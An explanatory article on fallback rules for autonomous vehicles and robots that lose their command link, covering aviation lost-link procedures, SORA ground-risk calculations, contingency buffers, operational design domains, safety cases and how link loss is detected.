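# Operating limits and fallback rules for autonomous vehicles and robots that lose contact with their operators

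## What a fallback rule is and why a vehicle needs one

Drones, driverless cars, uncrewed ships and mobile robots often work at a distance from the people responsible for them, and a radio link carries commands and data between the two. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) lists technical faults, excessive distance, mountains or buildings in the way, and deliberate interference as possible causes of link failure. A fallback rule sets in advance what the vehicle does if the link fails. It pairs a trigger, such as a lost link, with an action, such as returning to base, landing, stopping or carrying on.

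A robot standing in a corridor can often wait for its link to come back. An aircraft has to keep flying or come down, and waiting is only slightly easier for a car in a traffic lane.

### The link and how much depends on it

The uplink carries commands from the control station to the vehicle, and the downlink carries data back. For aircraft, according to the 2015 *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the uplink typically carries headings, altitudes, speeds and waypoints, along with weather updates and changes of flight plan on long trips. The downlink typically carries position, fuel or battery state, engine health and warnings of nearby traffic. It also has to make up for what a remote pilot cannot hear or feel, such as engine noise and vibration. Many links also carry a heartbeat, a short regular message that shows the connection still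 works.

A link can fail in only one direction, leaving the operator able to watch the vehicle but not command it (uplink failure), or to command it without seeing the effect (downlink failure). ICAO's definition of link loss, quoted in the *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar (SSR) Special Purpose Code* (2018) from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, depends on whether the pilot can still control the aircraft. A broader definition suits vehicles in general: a link is lost when the operator and machine can no longer exchange the commands or data that supervision needs.

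The effect of a lost link depends on the remote person's role. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes two cases from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time, so a lost link leaves the car without a driver. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and a person supplies information or advice when it needs help. Without the link, the car can still drive, but it may wait indefinitely behind an obstacle it cannot handle.

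In the loosest arrangement, which ICAO calls "human-on-the-loop", the operator only supervises. ICAO's example is collision avoidance, where the aircraft manoeuvres automatically and the pilot can abort the manoeuvre but should rarely need to. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer veto the vehicle's actions.

A vehicle can switch between these arrangements during a single trip, and the switch can leave a gap in control. Brettin and colleagues describe a driverless car that reaches roadworks its software cannot handle. A remote operator takes over and steers it through, but the connection degrades halfway. The operator can no longer drive the car, and the automated system cannot take it back because the roadworks fall outside the conditions it was designed for. The car is then in what they call an undefined state. It might hit a construction worker, or brake at full force and be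 hit from behind. They doubt that such a vehicle could win approval without a safety driver on board. Their example is hypothetical, but the reasoning seems sound.

Operators buy better links to reduce the risk of losing contact. ICAO describes aircraft that carry two independent links, for example a direct radio and a satellite connection. But according to a paper for the 2023 radio conference of the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, interference or changes in how radio waves travel can interrupt even a link with many parallel components for longer than the acceptable limit. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough to support a safety case. They would let a remotely operated car drive only where it could bring itself to an adequate stop without help, so where it may go would depend more on the quality of its fallback than on the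 quality of the network.

### Authority granted before departure

After the link fails, the vehicle acts on authority that the operator granted earlier. *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012), a student project for the research organisation MITRE, says that the aircraft "becomes autonomous until the link is re-established". The word "autonomous" can mislead, because the aircraft in this account follows pre-programmed procedures. CANSO likewise describes the aircraft reverting to routes, altitudes and speeds that somebody entered before the failure. A person decided in advance what the aircraft would do, without knowing where it would be or what the weather would be like when the procedures took effect.

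This makes planning harder than it is for a crewed flight, where the planner can leave a good deal to the pilot's judgement. NASA's *Mission Planning Requirements Document* (2005), a preliminary draft on high-altitude uncrewed aircraft, points out that planners of uncrewed flights must allow for losing that judgement altogether, on missions that may last days or weeks. It suggests that operators may have to keep updating the contingency routes on board during the flight, for as long as the link works.

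A vehicle that loses contact can also simply continue its mission. The aircraft in *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* follows the last mission objectives it received until it lands or contact returns. That may be sensible if the objectives end in a landing. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes a case in which US Army pilots lost control of a hand-held drone over Columbus, Georgia. They told air traffic controllers that it was heading southwest and would run out of fuel in 40 minutes. The drone seems to have had no effective fallback, and its flight ended where the fuel ran out.

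### From an aim to an end state

Suppose a survey drone is photographing crops 3 km from its base, with a village in between. Its only rule for a failed connection is "if the link is lost, return to base". That rule is the visible part of a longer chain, which starts with what the operator wants from the whole mission and ends with the drone at rest.

| Part of the chain | What it is | For the survey drone |
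|---|---|---|
| Governance intent | An aim the operator sets for the whole mission before it starts | Protect life; stay out of closed airspace |
| Operating envelope | The measurable limits (place, height, speed, energy, weather) within which the machine may act | A boundary around the fields, a maximum height, a minimum battery charge |
| Trigger | A condition that software on board can test and that sets the rule off | The link is lost |
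| Fallback action | What the machine does once the rule fires: hold, continue, return, land, stop or shut down | Return to base |
| Safe end state | The condition in which the action should leave the machine | On the ground at base, motors off |

Governance intent is usually stated as ordinary ethical goals. The NASA planning draft, for example, has a "code of ethics" for uncrewed aircraft: avoid injury or loss of life, avoid loss of property, preserve the aircraft, and complete the mission. Software cannot test these goals directly, so the operating envelope has to restate them in quantities that sensors can measure. For road vehicles, the near equivalent of the envelope is the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, time of day) for which engineers designed an automated driving system.

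*Assured autonomy* (2025) assumes that every autonomous system will eventually meet conditions it was not validated for, and proposes a graded set of triggers in response. Crossing a hard threshold narrows the actions open to the system, a persistent breach makes it revert to conservative behaviour, and sustained high risk requires human authorisation before it commits to any action. A vehicle that has lost its link cannot get that authorisation. For any action the operator wanted to reserve for human judgement, the fallback rule must therefore either specify in advance when the vehicle may take it or forbid it.

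Different failures call for different actions. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) describes one scheme for a city drone. If an outside service drops out temporarily, the drone hovers. If communication fails permanently but the drone can still navigate, it returns to base. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its flight path, it makes an emergency landing. If even that is unsafe, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. Each successive action needs less working equipment but leaves the drone in a worse place. A drone under a parachute, for example, lands wherever the wind takes it.

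Ground robots can have a similar chain of fallback steps. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for robots in places such as care institutions, prescribes five steps for any exception. The robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits for human intervention. Waiting is a reasonable end state for a machine that can stand still. Notifying someone requires a working channel, so a robot that has lost its network would need another way to raise the alarm, perhaps a siren or a light. For road vehicles, the usual end state is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes reaching this condition as the main purpose of fallback manoeuvres and their triggers.

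### What "return to base" leaves open

The survey drone's rule names a trigger, an action and, by implication, an end state. An engineer who had to program it would still come back with questions:

- Which link? The drone may have one radio for flight control and another for its camera. Losing the camera feed spoils the survey but leaves the pilot in command.
- Lost for how long? A row of trees can block a signal for half a second. The operator has to choose a decision time, meaning how long the link may stay degraded before the machine declares it lost.
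- Which base? The take-off point is the common choice, but the crew may have driven on to the next field.
- By what path? The direct route crosses the village, and the operator's first aim was to protect life.
- With what energy? At 15 metres per second, 3 km takes 200 seconds in still air. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second it takes 600.
- What if the base is no longer safe? Somebody may have parked a tractor on the landing spot, and the operator who can see it has no means of telling the drone.

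Limited evidence suggests that imprecise fallback rules cause trouble. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* reports a search of online discussion threads in which the return-to-home setting was the most common cause of drones flying away from their owners. Forum posts are a poor sample, and owners may well misidentify the cause. Still, a drone with the wrong home point in memory would fly to that point instead of back to its owner, which would look the same as a flyaway.

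*DesCert* (2022), a work on designing software for certification, gives a fuller rule. If the drone receives no heartbeat from its ground station for 3 seconds, it flies to a preset rally point, loiters there and tries for 5 seconds to re-establish a stable connection. If that fails, it returns to its launch point and ends the mission. It also returns to its launch point after three dropouts, because the link has proved unreliable. If it loses satellite positioning, a separate rule has it eventually land at its last completed waypoint instead. The lost-link rule specifies which link must fail, for how long, and which base the drone returns to, but the route, the energy and the condition of the launch site need their own rules.

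### Early lost-link procedures in uncrewed aviation

Aviation authorities were asking for preset procedures by the early 2000s. A US Federal Aviation Administration order that took effect in February 2004 covered military uncrewed aircraft flying outside the restricted and warning areas normally set aside for them. Operators had to apply at least 60 days ahead and submit documents that included their "lost link/mission abort procedures". Applicants could largely decide what those procedures should contain.

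Sixty days of case-by-case review was too slow for anyone who hoped for a commercial market. Access 5, a project sponsored by NASA and industry, aimed to let high-altitude uncrewed aircraft file a flight plan and fly the same day, as crewed aircraft do. This required general rules for matters that operators had previously negotiated flight by flight. The NASA planning draft of February 2005 includes a lost-link rule. Planners prepare a route to a holding area near the landing airport, clear of normal traffic. The aircraft takes that route a set number of minutes after the link fails and stays in the holding area until contact returns.

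The rule has a trigger, a delay, a path and a place. Its weak point is the end state, because the rule doesn't limit how long the aircraft waits, and an aircraft cannot circle forever. Elsewhere, the draft gives an order of preference for where an aircraft should come down if a flight has to end abnormally: the planned airfield, another airfield for uncrewed aircraft, any other airfield, and finally an uninhabited area. At that stage, nobody had validated any of this in simulation or flight tests.

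NASA's *Contingency Management Requirements Document*, from September of the same year (2005), is an early written statement of the general idea. It defines a contingency as "an unforeseen event requiring a response", and contingency management as evaluating the event, deciding on a plan and carrying it out. A lost link only partly fits that definition, because operators can expect it to happen even though they can't predict when, so most of the evaluating and deciding can happen before takeoff. NASA's *Functional Requirements Document for HALE UAS Operations in the NAS Step 1*, from January 2006, gives the purpose as reducing the likelihood of loss of life or damage to property, and requires the system to deal with the most critical contingency first when several arise together. Both sets of requirements covered only flight above 43,000 feet, where there is little other traffic.

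In 2012, Dean and colleagues found that lost-link procedures still differed by manufacturer and operator, which made the aircraft unpredictable to controllers. ICAO's 2015 manual includes a model application form that makes much the same request as the American one of 2004. It asks the operator to describe the intended response to a partial or total loss of the link, such as automatic flight on a preprogrammed route, landing or flight termination.

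Shared rules came later and piece by piece. In November 2016 the United States introduced a transponder code, 7400, that an aircraft uses to signal a lost link to air traffic controllers. *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency* (Jung and Nag, 2020) reports nine requirements that the Federal Aviation Administration, industry and academia developed for communication and navigation failures in small drones. The ICAO Council approved the first international standards for the command link in March 2021, more than fifteen years after the Access 5 drafts.

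## From "protect life" to numerical limits

Engineers turn a governance goal such as "protect life" into the measurable limits of an operating envelope in six steps. They state the aim, list the hazards, choose a measure of risk, set an acceptable level of risk, derive limits from that level, and add margins for error.

For drones, the most detailed public method for turning "protect life" into numerical limits is probably the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Operators use it to apply for permission to fly missions that fall between everyday drone flying and fully certified aviation. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, wrote SORA and published the current edition, *SORA Main Body 2.5*, in 2024. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, publishes the EU version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

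### Aim, hazards, measure and acceptable level

SORA narrows "protect life" to preventing fatal injuries to third parties on the ground and in the air. EASA counts deaths because they are well defined and authorities almost always record them. The method does not count nonfatal injuries. It also excludes privacy, environmental damage and damage to critical infrastructure, although an authority can consider these separately.

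The list of hazards can get very long. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, gives a general form for each entry: an operating scenario, a state of the environment, and a decision by the system that could make the combination unsafe. For the survey drone in the previous section, one entry might be that the link has failed over the far field, a strong headwind is blowing, and the drone heads straight home across the village.

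SORA groups all such entries under a single event, loss of control of the operation. EASA applies the term to situations "whose outcome highly relies on providence" and to those that no contingency procedure can handle. A lost link therefore counts as a loss of control only if the fallback action also fails. If the drone returns as planned, the flight is abnormal but still under control. If the link fails once every 100 flight hours and the fallback fails in one of every 100 such cases, lost links add 0.0001 loss-of-control events per hour, or one every 10,000 hours.

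JARUS set the acceptable risk to people on the ground at fewer than one death per million flight hours. Its target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mostly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to third parties than crewed aviation does, reasoning that society already accepts that risk. The comparison depends on accident records, and the UK CAA reports in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* that it is working with JARUS on updated accident data.

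The target rate is borrowed from crewed aviation, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a direct comparison can mislead because the public may judge an autonomous system differently from an equivalent one under human control. The target also doesn't limit the total number of deaths, because it is a rate. A drone industry that flies a million hours a year could meet it with up to one expected death a year, and one that flies 100 million hours could meet it with up to 100.

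### The ground-risk formula

The calculation for people on the ground follows the order of events in a crash: the drone goes out of control, hits someone, and kills them.

> expected deaths per flight hour = loss-of-control events per hour × area struck × people per unit area × share of people unsheltered × chance of death if struck

A drone might go out of control 0.0001 times per flight hour and strike 10 square metres when it crashes. If the population density below is 500 people per square kilometre, or 0.0005 per square metre, that area contains 0.005 people on average. If 40% of them are unsheltered, each crash strikes 0.002 people on average, and if half of those struck die, it causes 0.001 deaths. Multiplying by 0.0001 crashes per hour gives 0.0000001 deaths per hour, or one death in ten million flight hours, which is a tenth of the SORA target.

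To turn the target into a limit, the operator fixes every factor except density and solves for it:

> maximum density = 0.000001 ÷ (0.0001 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.005 people per square metre = 5,000 per square kilometre

A limit of 5,000 leaves no room for error. On a warm evening when everybody is outdoors, the unsheltered share rises from 0.4 to 1 and the correct limit drops to 2,000. If the drone fails ten times as often as its maker believes, the limit drops to 500. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them makes the limit wrong by a factor of ten. An operator with little flight history might sensibly start at 500.

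EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) treat the area a crashing drone strikes mainly as a strip. Its width is that of the drone plus a standing person, and its length is the ground the drone covers while descending through the last 1.8 metres, the height of that person. At the assumed glide angle of 35 degrees, that length is about 2.6 metres. Larger aircraft also slide after they hit the ground, so the standard values rise from 6.5 square metres for drones up to 1 metre across to 65 square metres for those up to 3 metres and 65,000 square metres for those up to 40 metres. EASA assumes that anyone inside this area dies, so an operator who uses its figures should not multiply by a separate probability of death.

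A single figure for a whole flight can hide a stretch where the risk is high. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2018) uses the same measure, deaths per flight hour, but computes it almost continuously along the flight path, which makes it easier to see what raises the risk. A planner could use this approach to compare two routes home for a drone that has lost its link.

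Under SORA, the operator can skip most of this arithmetic. The operator reads a ground risk class from a table, using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density under the flight. Each tenfold rise in density raises the class by one. The ground risk class and a similar class for air traffic then determine an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level requires the operation to go out of control less often and the operator to produce stronger evidence. In effect, using SORA amounts to solving the same equation for the failure rate instead of the density.

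The fallback route can greatly change the requirements for the survey drone. If the drone measures less than 1 metre across and stays over large fields with fewer than five people per square kilometre, it falls into ground risk class 2. For low flights, EASA suggests a population map with cells 200 metres square, and a cell with 40 residents has a density of 1,000 people per square kilometre. If the planned return route crosses such a cell in the village, the whole flight moves to class 5, because the most crowded part of the area determines the class. In airspace with a low but real chance of meeting other aircraft, this raises the assurance level from II to IV. At level II, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies, but at level IV the applicant needs a design verification report from EASA. Showing that most villagers are indoors could lower the ground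 risk class by one or two. A return route around the village might avoid the increase altogether.

### Volumes and buffers

Margins in SORA are mostly distances. The drone normally flies inside the flight geography, a volume that the operator draws around the planned routes. Any holding point must lie inside this volume, presumably including one where the drone would wait for its link to come back. A contingency volume surrounds the flight geography. A drone that enters the contingency volume is in an abnormal situation and must turn back or land safely. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the footprint of both volumes, where a drone that has also left the contingency volume should come down.

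Under EASA's worked method, the contingency volume must be wide enough to cover measurement errors, the distance flown before anyone reacts, and the distance needed to stop or turn back. A multirotor drone needs a distance of v² ÷ (2g × tan θ) to stop, where v is its speed, g is gravity and θ is its maximum pitch angle. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it needs v² ÷ (g × tan φ) to turn back, where φ is its roll angle.

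| Part of the contingency width | Multirotor at 10 m/s, 45° pitch | Fixed-wing at 30 m/s, 30° roll |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning error | 3 m | 3 m |
| Error in holding position | 3 m | 3 m |
| Map error | 1 m | 1 m |
| Distance flown in a 1-second reaction | 10 m | 30 m |
| Stopping or turning back | 5.1 m | 158.9 m |
| Total | 22.1 m | 195.9 m |

The manoeuvre distance grows with the square of speed. At the survey drone's speed of 15 metres per second, the total for a multirotor is about 33 metres.

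The one-second reaction time assumes that a person starts the manoeuvre, which is impossible once the link fails. An onboard geofence can react faster than a pilot, and EASA allows a shorter time for it. But if the drone relies on a lost-link rule that waits 3 seconds before acting, then at 10 metres per second it travels 30 metres before the manoeuvre starts instead of 10, and the required width grows from 22.1 to 42.1 metres. An operator who copies the standard figure without checking what triggers the manoeuvre could set a boundary that is too narrow when the link fails.

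The buffer depends on height. For the slower drone, with a planned ceiling of 100 metres, EASA adds 1 metre for altimeter error, 7 metres for a climb during the reaction time and 5.1 metres for forward speed that turns into height, for a total of 113.1 metres. The simplest rule sets the buffer's width equal to this height plus half the drone's size, so a 1.5-metre drone needs about 114 metres. For multirotors, EASA also accepts a calculation of the fall. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes 4.8 seconds to fall 113.1 metres, and at 10 metres per second it travels 48 metres forward in that time. Adding half the drone's size gives a buffer of about 49 metres.

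The required buffer width depends heavily on the fallback action. In EASA's example, a fixed-wing drone reaches a height of 149.5 metres and can glide 20 metres forward for every metre it drops. If the fallback is only to switch off the engine, the drone could glide 2,990 metres, so the buffer has to be that wide. If the drone also locks its control surfaces so that it cannot glide, 151 metres is enough.

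A parachute softens the impact but lets the wind carry the drone. Suppose the parachute opens in one second and lowers a multirotor at 5 metres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second. A drone at a height of 113.1 metres then needs a buffer of about 236 metres, roughly twice the width that the simplest rule requires.

An operator with a fixed plot of land can work inwards from its edges. If the plot is 400 metres wide and closed to the public, a 114-metre buffer and a 22-metre contingency margin on each side leave a strip about 128 metres wide to fly in. The narrower buffer from the fall calculation leaves about 258 metres. Operators have an incentive to pick the formula that gives the larger working area, and EASA asks them to record their inputs and calculations so the authority can follow them.

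### The operational design domain of a driverless car

A driverless car cannot keep a buffer of this kind around it, because pedestrians uninvolved in the trip may stand a metre away. Its envelope therefore consists largely of operating conditions, which its makers list in the operational design domain.

Hawkins and colleagues treat that domain as one case of a more general operational domain model, which sets out where and under what conditions a system can operate with acceptable safety. They cite a taxonomy that the US road safety agency NHTSA compiled from more than 50 sources, with sample domains for functions such as automated highway driving. Nobody has assured a function's safety outside its domain.

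It is hard to decide how much detail a domain should include. A domain for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area has to include people, but Hawkins and colleagues argue that it should list children and adults separately, because the differences between them affect safety. A domain for an office robot has to state what the doors are made of, since some sensors cannot detect translucent material. But with too much detail, there are too many combinations to analyse. Engineers who set operating envelopes for language models face much the same choice.

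A drone operator can derive a density limit from a target by division, but a rule such as "no driving in heavy rain" can't be derived as simply from "fewer than so many deaths". Engineers have to identify the scenarios that could occur inside the proposed domain, show that the car can handle them, and shrink the domain where it can't. Hawkins and colleagues consider it impossible to list every scenario for an urban street. Some hazardous situations inside the permitted domain will therefore go unassessed.

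Crossing the limit is also harder to detect for a car than for a drone, which can compare its position with a boundary. The car has to detect fog or unusual roadworks with the same sensors that those conditions may impair. If the car depends on remote assistance, a working link is also one of the conditions, so losing the link takes the car outside its domain even if nothing on the road has changed.

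### Linking the aim to evidence

Engineers write a safety case to show that the limits serve the aim, because a list of limits alone does not show this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins and colleagues provide templates for such arguments.

The engineers' top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. They support it with one claim about operation inside the defined operating context and another about operation outside it. For operation inside that context, they have to show that they have identified the hazardous scenarios and sufficiently reduced the risk from each one. They do this through a safe operating concept, a specification of what the system must do and avoid. They break the specification down into requirements for the whole system, its subsystems and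 its components, and each requirement needs evidence.

Part of the argument for the survey drone might go like this. The drone is safe enough if it causes fewer than one death per million flight hours. One hazardous scenario is that the link fails while the drone is flying towards the village. The operating concept requires the drone to stay out of the village airspace, with or without a link. The flight controller must therefore stop the drone within 5.1 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second. The evidence is a set of flight tests in which engineers cut the link and measured the stopping distance.

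A reviewer can challenge any part of this argument, for example by asking whether the tests included a tailwind or whether the village is the only populated place within reach. Hawkins and colleagues mark points in their templates where the engineers must justify their confidence in something the argument relies on, such as the completeness of the list of hazards. This requirement is probably the most useful feature of a safety case for lost-link rules, because a rule can pass every test and still be unsafe if the list omits an important hazard.

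The templates do not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues assume an acceptable definition and leave the legal and ethical questions behind it to other guidance. A well-built safety case can therefore use evidence to show that a system meets a numerical limit without showing that the limit is a good interpretation of "protect life".

SORA ends with its own safety case, the comprehensive safety portfolio. EASA grades each safety measure on how much it reduces risk and how certain that reduction is, then uses the lower grade. A measure that reduces risk moderately but has weak evidence therefore gets a low grade. For low-grade requirements, a declaration by the operator is usually enough, although the authority can ask for more. At the lower risk levels, that declaration may be the only evidence that a requirement has been met.

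### Where the limits and the aim come apart

Suppose a drone is carrying a defibrillator to somebody whose heart has stopped. At the SORA target, a ten-minute flight has about a one in six million chance of killing a person on the ground. If only one delivery in 100 saved a life, the expected benefit would be 60,000 times the expected harm. The figure of one in 100 is invented, but the benefit would still far exceed the harm if the true figure were much lower. The ground-risk formula leaves out this benefit because it covers only the people the drone might kill. It may even include the patient among them as a third party, since an unconscious person cannot agree to take part in the operation.

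One reason to leave out the benefit is that the people under the flight path have not agreed to carry any risk for the patient. Another is that an operator who could offset deaths against rescues would have a motive to exaggerate the rescues. But the omission affects the fallback rule. If the link fails halfway, returning to base may satisfy every limit and leave the patient without a defibrillator, while continuing might pose no more risk to third parties, depending on the route. The operator has to rank these conflicting aims in the written rules.

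Average population density can also hide the risk to crowds. A meadow of one square kilometre might be empty all week except for one hour, when 10,000 people gather there. The weekly average is about 60 people per square kilometre. With the failure rate, area and chance of death from the earlier example, and everybody outdoors, that average gives about one death in 33 million flight hours, well within the target. During the gathering, the figure is one in 200,000, five times the target. The weekly average would be appropriate for a drone that flew at random times, but not for one that films the gathering.

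SORA deals with part of this by using the highest population density in the area where the drone flies or may fall. Beyond the ground risk buffer, it uses the average density because a runaway drone could go in any direction. It also sets separate limits for crowds within one kilometre. For instance, at the two lowest assurance levels, a drone up to 1 metre across needs only the weakest containment measures if no nearby crowd exceeds 40,000 people. EASA describes the crowd sizes as orders of magnitude because measuring them exactly is impractical.

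The highest density figure is only as accurate as the map it comes from. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) note that census maps show where people live, which is roughly where they are at night. The maps can be badly wrong by day for beaches, stadiums, stations and industrial areas. These and similar places cover less than 2% of the land, but EASA expects drones to fly over them more often than that share suggests. Its solution is to display a warning and let each country assign a substitute value. One value per type of land is still crude. In estimates for 2011, built-up sports and leisure sites had a median daytime density of 770 people per square kilometre, while the busiest 5% had more than 8,000.

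Operators can argue for a lower population density than the assigned one. In EASA's example, a beach is assigned up to 50,000 people per square kilometre but may have 0.5 in winter. The operator could promise to fly only from October to April and to inspect the beach in person on sunny non-working days. For a stadium, the operator could check the schedule of events. These measures are sensible for a planned flight but help less if a drone loses its link and returns by a route that nobody has inspected that day.

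Even the size of the map squares changes the calculated population density. In *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert give the example of a single house with four residents. The density is 4 people per square kilometre on a grid of one-kilometre squares, but 100 on a grid of 200-metre squares. They propose an optional correction that averages a square with its eight neighbours, and concede that this sometimes raises the risk class instead of lowering it. Markert worked for a drone operator that would benefit from lower risk scores, but the arithmetic is right. However, a coarse grid would count people up to a kilometre away from the flight, so neither grid size gives a true density.

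An operator can also meet the limits and still defeat their purpose. A design that injured many people but killed nobody would have a perfect score. EASA assigns no substitute density to roads and railways, because requiring a check each time a drone crossed one seemed too conservative. A drone could therefore come down on a busy motorway where the map showed nothing unusual, although the operator remains responsible for the number of people at risk. EASA also tells operators not to add areas they don't intend to use just to change the make-up of the surrounding land in the calculation, so regulators evidently expect some applicants to try to improve the number without reducing the risk.

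Regulators have answered such complaints largely on practical grounds. EASA's *CRD table of comments, responses and resulting text* collects comments on its model of the area struck in a crash. In it, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objected that a complete loss of power is unlikely to be the worst case, because a multirotor that loses some of its rotors and keeps correcting to stay level would hit the ground with more energy. The FAA recommended crash tests. EASA answered that tests would also require assumptions about failures, speeds, heights and the hardness of the ground, and that "some amount of uncertainty and simplifications" would have to remain. A Swiss industry association pointed out that the calculated area jumped between a drone of 1.00 metres and one of 1.01 metres. EASA explained that the model ignores sliding for drones up to 1 metre, and kept the rule.

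Crude limits are defensible because people can check and enforce them. An inspector can measure a drone, look up a map square and compare a flight log with a boundary. Until something goes wrong, nobody can check whether an operator has "protected life". A measure that tracked danger to life more closely, but relied on a dozen disputed inputs, would give applicants more to argue about. This seems a good defence of using SORA to decide who may fly.

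That argument is weaker as a defence of using the same limits after the link fails. While the link works, a pilot who sees a crowd on the beach can turn the drone away, whatever the map shows. A drone without a link may have only its stored limits to rely on, so an operator has reason to set stricter ones for the route home than for the survey.

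## How a machine decides that the link is lost

A drone's onboard software has to infer a link failure from missing messages, because nobody can send a message over the failed link to report it. At first, a dead radio has the same effect as a row of trees blocking the signal. The software therefore needs a test of whether the link is working and a limit on how long to wait before acting.

### Heartbeats and what they miss

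A machine usually tests the link by exchanging heartbeat messages with its operator's station. Jung and Nag describe NASA's 2019 drone trials in Reno and Corpus Christi, where ground stations typically sent heartbeats continuously and each drone acknowledged them. If the exchange stopped for a time the operator had set, such as 5 seconds, the drone flew back to its launch point.

One missing heartbeat is weak evidence that the link is lost, because radio links often lose packets. If a ground station sends one heartbeat a second over a link that loses 5% of them at random, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A machine that declares the link lost after three misses would therefore give a false alarm about once every two hours, compared with about once every 900 hours if it waited for five. Waiting helps less when losses come in clusters, as they tend to in practice.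 For example, a drone behind a building may lose every packet until it comes out.

A heartbeat also shows only that something is getting through. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), the international standard for the command link of remotely piloted aircraft, uses a broader test, under which a link is interrupted if it is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or too prone to errors. If the interruption lasts longer than the decision time, the link counts as lost.

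A weak link may carry heartbeats, which are tiny, but lose much of the flight data. Jung and Nag recommend that operators agree on a minimum data rate, enough for essentials such as position, speed and the state of the drone's equipment, and on a maximum round-trip time for a message and its reply. They would count the link as lost when the data rate stays below the minimum for longer than that time.

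Delay is harder to detect than lost messages. If every heartbeat arrives one second late, a counter of missing heartbeats does not detect the delay, so the software has to compare time stamps or time the replies. *Fly0* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much delay can affect a drone that follows written instructions, such as flying to the front of a tree. A language model on a remote server finds the target in the camera image once every second or two, and software on board converts the target's location in the image into a position and flies the drone there.

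| Network condition | Tasks completed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.9% | 7% |
| 300 milliseconds of extra delay | 60.4% | 9% |
| 1 second of extra delay | 55.2% | 12% |
| 5% of packets lost | 58.6% | 10% |
| 10-second outage | 53.9% | 11% |

A steady one-second delay did almost as much harm as ten seconds without any service. The collision figures need some caution because Xu and colleagues counted every takeover by the safety pilot as a collision, and they let the pilot take over when communication failed. The delayed link also carried only guidance on where to go, and a person steering remotely would probably tolerate less delay.

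A heartbeat test can miss a failure in one direction. If only the downlink fails, the drone still receives every heartbeat while the operator looks at a frozen screen. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, describes an optional setting for this case. The drone's telemetry radio reports whether the ground station is receiving its signal, and the drone follows its fallback rule if the station isn't. The simpler setting checks only for heartbeats.

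Some receivers keep sending the autopilot what looks like valid input after they lose the signal. Certain very old models repeat the last steering commands and set the throttle to its minimum, and users can program newer ones to output preset values. ArduPilot warns that these preset values can crash a drone that is already landing because its battery is low. If the drone drops out of radio range as it descends, the values can switch it to a different flight mode, which cancels the landing.

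ICAO requires automatic monitors on the aircraft and at the control station that alert the pilot when either end stops transmitting or receiving. The monitors must also alert the pilot if they fail.

### From degradation to recovery

In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare a failing link to a phone call on a train entering a long tunnel. The sound breaks up, then conversation becomes impossible, and the call drops only later. They divide this process into steps using a timeline that the firm Cavan Solutions drew up for the FAA in 2020.

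| Point | What happens |
|---|---|
| Degradation begins | The decision time starts to run |
| T0 | The decision time runs out and the system declares the link lost. The aircraft sets its transponder to 7400 and begins the first phase, usually by continuing on its current route |
| T1 | The second phase begins. The aircraft may divert, hold at a set point or carry on to its destination |
| T2 | The link works again |
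| T3 | The pilot and controllers have brought the aircraft back to normal operation |

The first phase, from T0 to T1, gives controllers time to notice the problem and move other traffic out of the way. It should last long enough for them to respond. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues investigated their response times in a simulation for the FAA (*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures*, 2020).

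Before T0, controllers may have no sign that anything is wrong, because the transponder code changes only when the system declares the link lost. A long decision time therefore delays their response as well as the aircraft's. ICAO gives no number, saying only that the decision time must suit the management and safety needs of the airspace. Sakakeeny and colleagues report that a 2020 working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft proposed default decision times of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds en route. At 160 knots, an aircraft flies about 2.5 km in 30 seconds and 19.8 km in 240 seconds.

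The shorter value near airports makes sense because aircraft there fly closer together and change course more often. En route, an aircraft that stays on its cleared path for four minutes is at least doing what controllers expect.

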